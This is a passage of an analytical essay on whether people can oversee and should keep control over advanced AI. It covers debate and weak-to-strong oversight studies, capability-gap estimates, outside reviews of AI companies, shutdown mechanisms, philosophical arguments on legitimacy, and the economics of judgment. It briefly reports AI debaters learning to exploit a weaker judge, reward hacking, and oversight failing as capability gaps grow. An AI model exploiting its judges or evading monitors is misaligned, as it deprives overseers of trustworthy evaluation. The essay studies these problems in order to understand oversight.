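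Debate could also narrow the question until the judge can answer it. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and the judge has time to assess only one. The critic says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds a single step remains. This works only if the critic can find the error and the judge assesses the last step correctly. Some long arguments are wrong even though neither debater can find the faulty step, and theorists have tried to reduce this problem with new debate rules. In the retirement plan, the last step might be a claim that employers will keep older workers on, which is about as hard to judge as the plan itself.

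Debate raised judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% in a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, which Margondai and colleagues review. The judges answered questions about a text they could not read, while the debaters could read and quote it, so debate gave the judges information they lacked. When Kenton and colleagues tested debate the same year on tasks without hidden information, the gains shrank or vanished. Those tasks are closer to the problem of overseeing a superhuman strategist, because the overseer may have every document and still not understand the strategy.

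*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also used no hidden documents. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The five human experiments had 507 judges in all, who were not experts in the topics. About half began with a false general belief about the topic they judged. The judges chose between a true statement and a false one. In the comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

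| Judge | Method | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People | Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

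Debate, unlike a lone adviser, moved people towards the truth. But people who judged alone still ended up right less than 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and a supervisor with that accuracy doesn't control very much. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carries over to related questions, but a p-value of 1.0 doesn't support that. More usefully, they found that judges who felt very confident after a debate were more often right, so a supervisor might act on the confident verdicts and send the others elsewhere.

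The mixed results for AI judges matter because people could never judge every exchange used to train a model, so developers would like a weaker, trusted model to do most of the judging. Carro and colleagues found that debate gave such judges no comparable benefit in most settings and sometimes made them less accurate.

Other work from 2026 is similarly mixed. Carro and colleagues describe one project in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved their mathematical reasoning but also taught them to exploit the judge. In another, debate training led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the task was for) than a standard method that uses AI feedback. In a third, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

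Some of debate's advantage may come from comparing it with a weak adviser. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that a single adviser is artificially weak if it has to defend an answer it would not have given. This applies to Carro and colleagues' experiment with the 507 judges. A real adviser usually recommends what it thinks best, so debate would have to beat a better adviser than the one they used.

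It isn't clear that the two systems should compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which they worked through their disagreement step by step and presented the judge with an agreed answer. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while two stronger groups did 2.8% and 3.7% worse. Weak judges apparently find an agreed answer easier to check than a debate between two skilled opponents. But cooperation gives neither system a reason to expose a mistake they share or something both would benefit from hiding, so weak judges who rely on this method have to trust the systems more.

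### Learning from a weaker teacher

A second approach, weak-to-strong training, accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes and asks whether the stronger system can learn the right lesson anyway. Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having a weak model label examples and training a stronger model on the labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the training recovered:

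(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 90% if trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 80% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered two-thirds of the gap. Margondai and colleagues summarize the experiments as showing that strong models recovered much of the gap but not all of it.

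A student model can outperform the teacher that labels its training data because it already has most of the relevant knowledge, and the labels mainly indicate which task to do. If the teacher's errors are scattered, they form no pattern for the student to learn. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the student can learn them. For example, if human raters consistently mistake confident policy advice for good advice, a strong model can learn to do the same. Measuring whether the student has outperformed its teacher requires correct labels, and nobody will have those for questions that only a superhuman system can answer.

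### How the capability gap affects oversight

People might instead supervise a very strong system through a ladder of intermediate ones. They would check a model slightly more capable than themselves, use it to check a stronger one, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how well this could work, using Elo scores, the ratings that chess players use. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about 9% of the points. The paper estimates how models' general capability translates into success in four games between an overseer and a stronger system. At a general gap of 400 points, the overseer's side succeeded at these rates:

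- 51.7% in a debate
- 13.5% in Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify the hidden culprits among them
- 10.0% in looking for a flaw that the other side had deliberately planted in a computer program
- 9.4% in a war game

The overseer's success rates fell further when the system under oversight was stronger. These rates come from games between AI models, so they don't measure how often people would succeed. Still, they suggest that the capability gap alone doesn't determine whether oversight works, because at the same gap, the overseer had even odds in one game and about one chance in ten in two of the others.

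Adding steps to the ladder makes each one easier but creates more steps that can fail. If five steps each succeed 90% of the time, independently, the whole ladder works 59% of the time. With ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, it works 60% of the time. Smaller steps therefore help only if the risk at each step falls faster than the number of steps rises.

According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), earlier experiments with weak AI judges similarly found that oversight is possible in some circumstances but breaks down when the capability gap becomes too large. The paper studies when a person should step in, assuming that human attention should be used sparingly. It proves that people can safely keep oversight to a minimum under certain conditions. But establishing that a particular system meets those conditions may be as hard as overseeing it.

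### What a person in the loop can do

Governments have mostly relied on a simpler method, requiring a person to oversee the system. Margondai and colleagues report that Green reviewed 41 such policies in 2022 and concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. Green also argued that the policies can do harm by making flawed systems look legitimate. An agency using a poor algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who approves every decision. Legal scholars have made the same criticism of Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which calls for effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

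The engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of the difficulty in 1983. Automation takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves people the hardest ones. It also leaves them to watch a machine that rarely fails, which people do poorly. The policies Green studied concerned algorithms far less capable than today's models, so a more intelligent system seems likely to be harder to oversee. However, an official can question a language model, as the people who improved on GPT-4o's answers did, but can't question a risk score.

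In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", as opposed to a token human presence. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and its results must be traceable to someone who properly understands it.

An AI that dispatches ambulances meets the first condition if it sends the nearest crew to a child who has stopped breathing rather than to a man with a broken wrist, and if it would change its priorities when the people in charge had good reason to change theirs. It meets the second if someone who understood what the system could and couldn't do put it into service and accepted responsibility for the results. Having a clerk click "approve" 400 times a day may satisfy neither condition. Neither condition requires a person to review every dispatch or to be better at dispatching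 than the machine.

The "proper understanding" is the hard part. People can't follow all the reasoning of a system that reasons better than they do, but they may be able to learn where it fails, much as pilots learn an aircraft's limits without knowing every circuit. That takes measurement, and Margondai and colleagues propose that regulators set standards for how well the person and the machine perform together, such as the share of errors they detect, instead of merely requiring a person in the loop. Regulators could use such standards to establish whether someone has control, but not whether that person has the right to exercise it.

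### Outside review and the power to stop

Nearly all the evidence about controlling the most advanced systems comes from the companies that build them. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reasoning can be sound for current models, but it would not apply to a more capable model or give any reason to think that people could control it.

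Jurkovic and colleagues' review was narrow, relying entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for the two documents it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

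Greater access did not let the public see much of the key evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

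Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that outsiders should be able to read the evidence on difficult scientific questions and form their own view, rather than having to trust an evaluator's judgment. This would also help them tell rigorous evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might undermine human control. If so, even a wise and independent board would currently lack much of what it needs to decide. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

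Companies have been clearer about how they would stop a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The report also says the company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

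Thirty-five seconds is fast for an organisation, but it excludes the time before somebody gives the order, which could be a week if nobody notices the problem. Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. Automatic stops avoid the wait for a human decision, but they work only for events that the designers anticipated and the monitors can detect.

Reviews help people control AI systems by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any advanced model continues reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in the aviation and nuclear industries. Training would then stop unless someone could make the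 case for continuing, even if nobody had caught the model misbehaving. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation.

OpenAI has also proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The limits would rise as people became more capable and more confident in the safeguards. The first safety check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check. It does address a weakness of any power to stop, that a company using it alone may fall behind its competitors.

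### Wisdom and technical means

To stop a dangerous system, someone has to notice the danger, the people in charge have to decide to stop it, and the stop has to work. Suppose the chances of these steps are 50%, 90% and 99%, which gives a 45% chance of stopping the system. Leaders who always made the right decision would raise this only to about 50%, while monitoring that noticed 90% of dangers would raise it to 80%. But if competitive pressure led the leaders to decide to stop only 30% of the time, the original chance would be 15%, and the better monitoring would raise it only to 27%.

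The numbers are invented, but they show why the control half of the fourth premise fails as it stands. Wisdom can improve the decision to stop, but it can't make up for failing to notice a problem. Good sense wouldn't let a person check 17 million lines of proof by reading them, or find a well-hidden flaw in a program. Those tasks need proof checkers, monitors, secure computers and reliable ways to halt a job, some of which now work much better than others.

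Wisdom matters most before an emergency. People have to decide what the system is for, and which decisions not to delegate because nobody could tell whether the system was making them well. They also have to insist that the checks not depend on the system being checked, which Barings failed to do. A judge who has just read a persuasive debate needs enough humility to say that they still don't know which side is right. All of this requires people to recognize the limits of their knowledge, and no monitoring tool can make them act on those limits.

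The people who now have the power to stop a new AI model are also badly placed to use that power wisely. In experiments on Solomon's paradox, people reasoned less wisely about problems in which they had a stake, and an AI company's leaders have an enormous stake in whether its next model goes ahead. This is a reason to give some of that power to people outside the company, who would need to see the evidence that companies now redact.

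## Whether people should decide even where AI decides better

People want to control AI partly because it may be dangerous. Suppose it were safe and made better decisions than people, so that more patients survived and governments wasted less money. Anyone who still wanted people to decide would need a reason other than better results. Philosophers worked out several such reasons before language models existed, mostly while defending democracy. These reasons concern legitimacy, a decision-maker's right to decide and be obeyed, rather than the quality of the decisions. Someone who thinks that only results matter can reject them all, unless they count self-government among the results worth having.

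### Knowing better and being in charge

Plato wanted philosophers to rule because they knew what was good. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others how to govern a country, but denies that this puts them in charge. A dietician may know exactly what you should eat but still has no right to lock your fridge. Applied to AI, Estlund's argument has four premises:

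1. An AI may know better than people which policies are best.
2. Knowing what is best doesn't give anyone the right to command other people.
3. That right needs a justification that everyone subject to the commands could accept, apart from those whose objections are unreasonable.
4. Some reasonable people would not accept an AI as their ruler, however competent it was.

So governing well would not by itself give an AI the authority to govern. But if ministers let 5,000 patients a year die whom an AI would have saved, the AI's lack of authority would be little comfort to the families. Joseph Raz's theory of authority strengthens this objection. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves. An AI that decided better would seem to meet that condition.

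Estlund thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to do better than choosing at random, so he wouldn't defend a parliament that did worse than chance. Raz makes an exception for matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. The objection also assumes that people must obey the AI to benefit from it, but ministers could take its advice and keep the power to refuse. Keeping human authority would then lose lives only when ministers wrongly refused the advice. That could still be a lot of lives, since even highly trained people often reject good advice from a machine.

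### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher examines government by algorithm. His argument has two premises:

1. Public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and can understand how officials reach them.
2. The more officials rely on complex algorithms, the less people can do either.

If both are true, an algorithm can make a government less legitimate while making it more effective. The philosopher Seth Lazar adds that people with power must justify what they use it for, how they use it, and why they should be the ones to have it. Good results help justify only what the power is used for. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Lazar also argues that officials owe explanations to the whole public, not just to the person affected, because citizens who authorise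 a government need to know whether it is using its power properly.

One reply is that whoever deploys the system can be held responsible for its decisions. Nobody knows exactly how general anaesthetics work, but hospitals are still responsible for the patients who receive them. If an AI wrongly refuses a family housing benefit, a court can make the agency that used it pay, whether or not anyone understands the AI.

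Liability gives the agency a reason to be careful. But to get any money, the family must first show that the refusal was wrong, and for that they need to know the grounds. An official who doesn't understand the system can't explain them. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari as fearing that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. If that happened, no official would be able to give reasons for such decisions, even though officials could still be blamed for them.

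An AI might well explain a refusal more clearly than an overworked official would. It would be hard to check that the explanation matched the real grounds, but this is also true of officials' explanations. The demand for reasons therefore supports published rules, grounds that an outsider can test, and an appeal to someone with the knowledge and power to reverse the decision. A machine's decision could meet those conditions, which many human decisions don't meet. Danaher's requirement that people take part goes further, but it needs an account of why taking part matters.

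### Running one's own life

John Stuart Mill gave such an account in *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote that a person's own way of living is best because it is their own, and not because it is best in itself. Spelled out for AI:

1. A life is a person's own only if that person makes the decisions that shape it.
2. If an AI makes those decisions, the person doesn't, even if the life goes well.
3. People have reason to want a life that is their own as well as one that goes well.

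The same reasoning applies to countries. Manuel Quezon, later president of the Philippines, said under American rule that he would prefer a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects on similar grounds that even optimistic visions of the future with AI leave little room for self-determination.

But people can validly delegate decisions. Patients ask doctors to choose for them, and parliaments have let independent central banks set interest rates, partly because politicians are tempted to cut rates before elections. If citizens freely voted to let an AI govern, respecting their self-government would seem to require accepting the result.

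Whether people should hand decisions to an AI that decides better depends on whether they could change their minds. Mill thought that nobody could freely sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified letting them choose. The Roman republic gave dictators emergency powers for up to six months, and that worked for centuries. In 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life, and the republic never recovered. A parliament can take back control of interest rates from a central bank by passing a law, but only while somebody outside the bank still knows how to set them. A permanent handover to AI would also bind children who had never voted on it.

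People can also lose control without ever delegating it. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, describes a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball as saying people agree "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. Teslo heard much the same from someone building AI at a large company, who called rule by AI "not my preferred outcome". If every agency and company hands over a little control because it expects the others to, they may produce a handover that nobody chose, which the argument from delegation can't justify.

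### Goals that don't exist until people choose them

The arguments so far apply even if there is a best decision that an AI could know. But some choices may not have one. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be so different in kind that neither is better, yet they aren't equally good. In such cases, she thinks people can create a reason for one option by committing to it.

Suppose a town can turn an old railway yard into a park or a concert hall. There may be no fact about the residents that settles which they should want. If they choose the hall and spend ten years building it, they come to care about music as a town, which gives them new reasons to support it. The argument depends on three premises: the evidence leaves some choices open, committing to an option can make it the right one for the people who commit, and nobody else can make that commitment for them. If these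 hold, an AI can't be better than the residents at finding the right answer before they commit, because it is their commitment that makes an option right.

But an AI might be able to predict what people would choose on reflection. Doctors already rely on such predictions, usually from relatives, when a patient is unconscious. A 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other stand-ins predicted patients' wishes correctly only 68% of the time, and researchers have since proposed software to predict them more accurately. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested an AI that would similarly act on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and had thought longer.

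Predicting what someone would choose is a good substitute for asking them when they can't choose, as when a patient is unconscious. If the patient is awake, a doctor should ask, even if the answer is nearly certain. If pollsters could forecast an election perfectly, a government that cancelled the vote would still wrong the voters, because a vote gives the winner authority as well as revealing what people want. There may also be no definite answer to predict. If residents were choosing between plans, their choice on reflection could depend on which plan they heard about first, and an AI that simulated their reflection would have to pick an order.

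This protects fewer choices than it may seem to. People often know what they want and lack only information about how to get it, and in those cases a better-informed adviser has a better answer.

### A scan, a sentence and a budget

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Schneier (2025) distinguishes fact-based decisions from judgment-based ones. He argues that if an AI is better at telling whether a tumour is cancerous, people should use it, but that decisions about justice and immigration policy should remain with people because they involve conflicts of value with no factual answer. This is roughly the distinction between factual and goal-setting judgment, though most real decisions need both.

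Reading a scan is the easiest case for AI, because nobody is being commanded and the patient can still refuse treatment. None of the four arguments gives a radiologist a claim to do the reading. But a screening programme also needs a threshold for calling people back. Suppose that, in every 10,000 scans, the programme finds 50 cancers and calls back 300 healthy people with a strict threshold, but finds 55 and calls back 900 with a looser one. Whether finding five more cancers justifies 600 more false alarms is a question of value, even though the task looks purely factual. People can answer it once for the whole programme, without reading any scans.

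Sentencing involves both a factual question, how likely an offender is to commit another crime, and a moral one, how much punishment they deserve. The demand for reasons is also strongest here, because the state is using force on someone who hasn't agreed to it. In 2016 Eric Loomis challenged a six-year sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen a risk score from a commercial program whose workings Loomis could not inspect. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, but ruled that judges may consider such a score only if they don't let it determine their decision.

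Leaving predictions to people can cause avoidable harm. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York data to simulate what would happen if an algorithm ranked defendants by risk to help decide whom to jail before trial. They estimated that this could reduce crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. These decisions are simpler than sentencing because they depend mostly on a prediction. Still, a court could use the better prediction in both cases and let a judge decide how much risk justifies prison and how much punishment fits the crime.

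Schneier suggests that machines might apply the rules people make and send the hard cases back to them. Whoever decides which cases are hard would hold part of a judge's power. If the machine decides, a defendant whose case it wrongly classifies as routine might never reach a person, so defendants would need a right to ask for one. Human discretion also has faults. One reader commented under Schneier's essay that people's answers to moral questions often depend on whether they are asked before or after lunch.

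All four arguments apply to a national budget. It takes people's money without their individual consent, they are entitled to know why, and it shapes what kind of country they live in. It also depends on forecasts of growth and tax revenue, which an AI may soon make better than any ministry. Britain already separates forecasting from budget decisions. An independent Office for Budget Responsibility produces the official forecasts, and the chancellor decides what to tax and spend.

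The same reader thought that once a society decides how to combine its members' values, there is probably a best answer, and that an AI could find it more easily. But deciding how to combine them is a large part of politics. Suppose there are three equal groups of voters. The first ranks hospitals first, then schools, then tax cuts. The second ranks schools first, then tax cuts, then hospitals. The third ranks tax cuts first, then hospitals, then schools. Two of the three groups prefer hospitals to schools, two prefer schools to tax cuts, and two prefer tax cuts to hospitals, so no option beats both of the others. Even an AI that knew every voter's ranking could not tell what the voters as a whole wanted until somebody chose a rule for combining the rankings.

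### The dispute of November 2026

These questions became a public quarrel among AI companies on November 25, 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were people familiar with the company's internal discussions. On this view, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show the cars are safer.

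The comparison with self-driving cars is weaker than it looks, because a passenger who never drives again still chooses the destination. Another of Schneier's readers had also pointed out that a society might understandably reject cars that killed fewer people overall, if it found the deaths they caused less acceptable.

Rival executives had been speaking against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". A spokesperson for Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

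Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposes AI governing society, but in many cases he wants AI to complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

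The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Most of those that Mills cites fit his distinction. In February Amodei said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which could mean surgery or flying an aircraft, and he has also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they decide worse. A passage in Amodei's 2024 essay fits less easily, because it describes a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources, and distributing a society's resources is a large part of governing it. The systems would do this according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on principles derived from human values. Amodei presented this as one possibility, not as a recommendation.

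Amodei's distinction is sound for cars and drugs but unclear for sentencing, where a judge both completes a task and governs someone. A more useful question would be whether a decision involves power over people who haven't agreed to it. None of these companies' leaders publicly defends rule by AI, and Castro observes that they may be closer in practice than their rhetoric suggests. They also all sell systems that do more and more of people's work, so their statements about human control are weak evidence of how much control their customers will keep.

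### Putting control above capability

Microsoft had already tried to turn the principle into rules in a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models, published on September 14, 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

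That ranking explicitly allows some worse outcomes. If a model could finish a useful job only by breaking a badly written rule, it would have to leave the job unfinished. The ranking also wouldn't necessarily lead people to make more of the decisions, because even a perfectly obedient model will make most of them if people keep asking it to.

OpenAI's proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people would also, if they held, make people wait longer for any cures that stronger systems could find. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, give human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, since they would rise over time.

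Neither policy settles which people should be in control. If a few executives used obedient AI systems to decide for everybody else, they could justify their authority no better than the AI could. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of companies and governments, should set the pace of AI development. This assembly would come much closer to the self-government these arguments defend, though it would still have to persuade companies and governments to obey it.

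### How much the arguments protect, and the price

The arguments strongly support people's claim to choose common goals, to set the terms on which anyone may use power over others, and to decide what to delegate and when to take it back. They also support a right to reasons and to an appeal heard by a human for anyone facing prison or the loss of a benefit. They give hardly any support for keeping people in expert work that serves goals somebody else has set, which is what most professionals do.

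When AI decides better, the harm from letting people decide depends on which part of the decision they keep. Suppose a country reads a million scans a year, 6,000 of them showing cancer, and that radiologists would miss 900 cancers and an AI 600. If radiologists had to make the final reading, 300 more cancers would be missed each year, and no one would gain any self-government. Letting people choose how suspicious a scan must be before it is flagged would do very little harm, because they could use the AI to predict the results of each option.

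Having people decide budgets could do a lot of harm. Voters would lose out whenever they rejected good advice, and they might also have to choose a slightly worse plan over the best one so that they could understand it and hold somebody to account for it. One bad budget could do more harm than years of misread scans. None of the four arguments establishes how much harm is too much, and few people would set the same limit for slower economic growth as for a preventable epidemic. In an epidemic, a government could give an AI wide powers for a few months, as the Romans did with their dictators, provided that the government kept people who could take over again.

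## What judgment earns when intelligence is cheap

People could keep the right to make decisions without being paid for it. Human judgment will keep its economic value only if somebody is willing to pay for it, and economists' models differ widely on whether anyone will, mainly because they make different assumptions about what machines will be able to do. In some models, cheap AI makes judgment more valuable, while in others even a very wise person could earn no more than the cost of the computing that would replace them.

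### Prediction and judgment

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) treats a decision as having two separate inputs, prediction and judgment. Prediction is information about the state of the world, such as whether a credit card payment is fraudulent. Judgment is working out what each result would be worth, such as how bad it is for a bank to refuse an honest customer compared with letting a thief through. The paper argues that recent advances in AI are all advances in prediction, so AI makes prediction cheap and leaves judgment to people.

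They use "judgment" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. They mean something close to goal-setting judgment, and they count much factual judgment as prediction. Their model starts from the assumption that AI predicts well, so AI's success at forecasting is not an objection to it.

A simplified case shows how the two inputs interact. Suppose a singer has one of two equally likely diseases. The standard treatment is worth 5 to her whichever she has. Surgery for the first disease would lengthen her life but damage her voice, and surgery for the second would save her voice but not lengthen her life. One of those results would be worth 10 and the other −2, but she has not yet worked out which.

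| What the singer knows | Best choice | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither her disease nor her preference | Treatment | 5 |
| Her disease only | Treatment | 5 |
| Her preference only | Treatment | 5 |
| Both | Surgery if it is worth 10, otherwise treatment | 7.5 |

If she knows neither, surgery is worth (10 − 2)/2 = 4 on average, so she takes the treatment. A perfect scan doesn't change this, because she would know what surgery would do but not whether she wanted it. Knowing only her preference doesn't help either, because she would still face an even chance of 10 or −2. If she knows both, she can choose surgery in the half of cases where it is worth 10 and the treatment in the rest, for an average of (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5.

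Working out what she wanted was worth nothing for this decision before the scan existed, and is worth 2.5 with it. It would be worth 1 if the scan gave an answer only 40% of the time. Economists call two inputs complements when one becomes worth more as the other gets cheaper. This complementarity is the best theoretical support for Turekian and colleagues' claim that abundant analysis makes judgment the scarce resource.

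The full model has exceptions. In it, judgment takes time, and the risky action might be better in both states or in neither. Someone who judges very quickly can examine both states without a prediction, and will sometimes find that the risky action is better in both. That person needs a prediction less, so when judgment is this fast, better judgment and better prediction substitute for each other. When judgment is very slow, people may not bother with it even if they have a prediction.

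### Judgment that loses value

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) show in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that a fall in the price of prediction makes some judgment more valuable and the rest less valuable. Suppose a firm can earn a safe 5 or back a venture that earns 10 in a good market and loses 2 in a bad one, with both markets equally likely. The venture may also have a hidden feature that raises or lowers the good-market payoff by 6, and an experienced manager might notice it.

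| What the manager notices | Value without a prediction | Value with a perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden opportunity (success is worth 16) | 2 | 0 |
| A hidden cost (success is worth 4) | 0 | 0.5 |

Without a prediction, the firm takes the safe option, and only finding a hidden opportunity can change that decision. The opportunity raises the venture's average value to (16 − 2)/2 = 7, which beats the safe option's 5. With a perfect prediction, the firm already backs the venture whenever the market will be good, so judgment can change its decision only by finding a hidden cost. When the market is good, which happens half the time, a manager who spots that cost lets the firm earn 5 from the safe option instead of 4 from the venture.

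Better prediction therefore favours the manager who finds reasons to hold back over the one who finds reasons to go ahead. The judgment of someone equally good at both could become less valuable overall. If hidden opportunities and hidden costs are equally common, noticing whichever is present is worth 1 on average without the prediction and only 0.25 with it. In this model, better prediction makes all-round judgment more valuable only if the venture's possible loss, compared with playing safe, is more than twice its possible gain. Here the loss is 7 and the gain is 5, so its value falls. The popular version of the theory, that better prediction makes judgment in general more valuable, is therefore an overstatement.

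People who spot opportunities fare better in a later model, though the opportunities are of a different kind. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) considers tools that replace skill in carrying out a task. It finds that these tools always complement the ability to recognise that a process is worth starting or improving. Whether other judgment gains depends on its type.

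People may also leave decisions to AI that they would have made better themselves. In the 2018 model, a manager who oversees more kinds of decisions judges each one less well. The manager does best by concentrating on the decisions where judgment matters most and letting the machine's prediction settle the others, including some the manager could have improved. If decisions where judgment matters a lot become more common, the manager concentrates further and hands over still more kinds of decisions. The manager keeps formal authority over them, but the machine has what Agrawal and colleagues call real authority.

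### When AI predicts the judgment

These results assume that only people can work out what an outcome is worth, as Agrawal and colleagues state openly. They also explain how this assumption could fail. Before a self-driving car can act on even good predictions about traffic, somebody must work out what it should do in each situation and encode that judgment. After that, nobody needs to pay for the same judgment again.

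AI can also learn judgments by watching people make them. When a manager overrules a machine because of a hidden cost, the decision becomes data, and with enough of it the machine can predict when the manager would object. Agrawal and colleagues mention three obstacles: some situations are too rare to learn from, people may keep the relevant information private, and employees who expect the machine to replace them have a reason to sabotage its training.

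Suppose an AI trained on thousands of patients' choices can predict which result the singer would prefer, and is right 90% of the time. If she relied on the scan and this prediction alone, she would get an average of 6.9. Working out her own preference would then add only 0.6, compared with 2.5 before. If the AI were right only 68% of the time, which is how often relatives and other stand-ins correctly predict patients' wishes, working out her own preference would still add about 1.9. She has the same right to choose in every case, but the economic value of her judgment shrinks as the AI's predictions improve.

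Agrawal and colleagues suggest that machines could handle both very common and very rare situations, leaving people to judge the cases in between. Those cases come up often enough for AI to recognise them but not often enough for anyone to have programmed a response. Machines could handle the very rare situations because, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, the best response to a situation nobody can predict is often a standard cautious rule, which a machine can follow.

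### The expert part of a job

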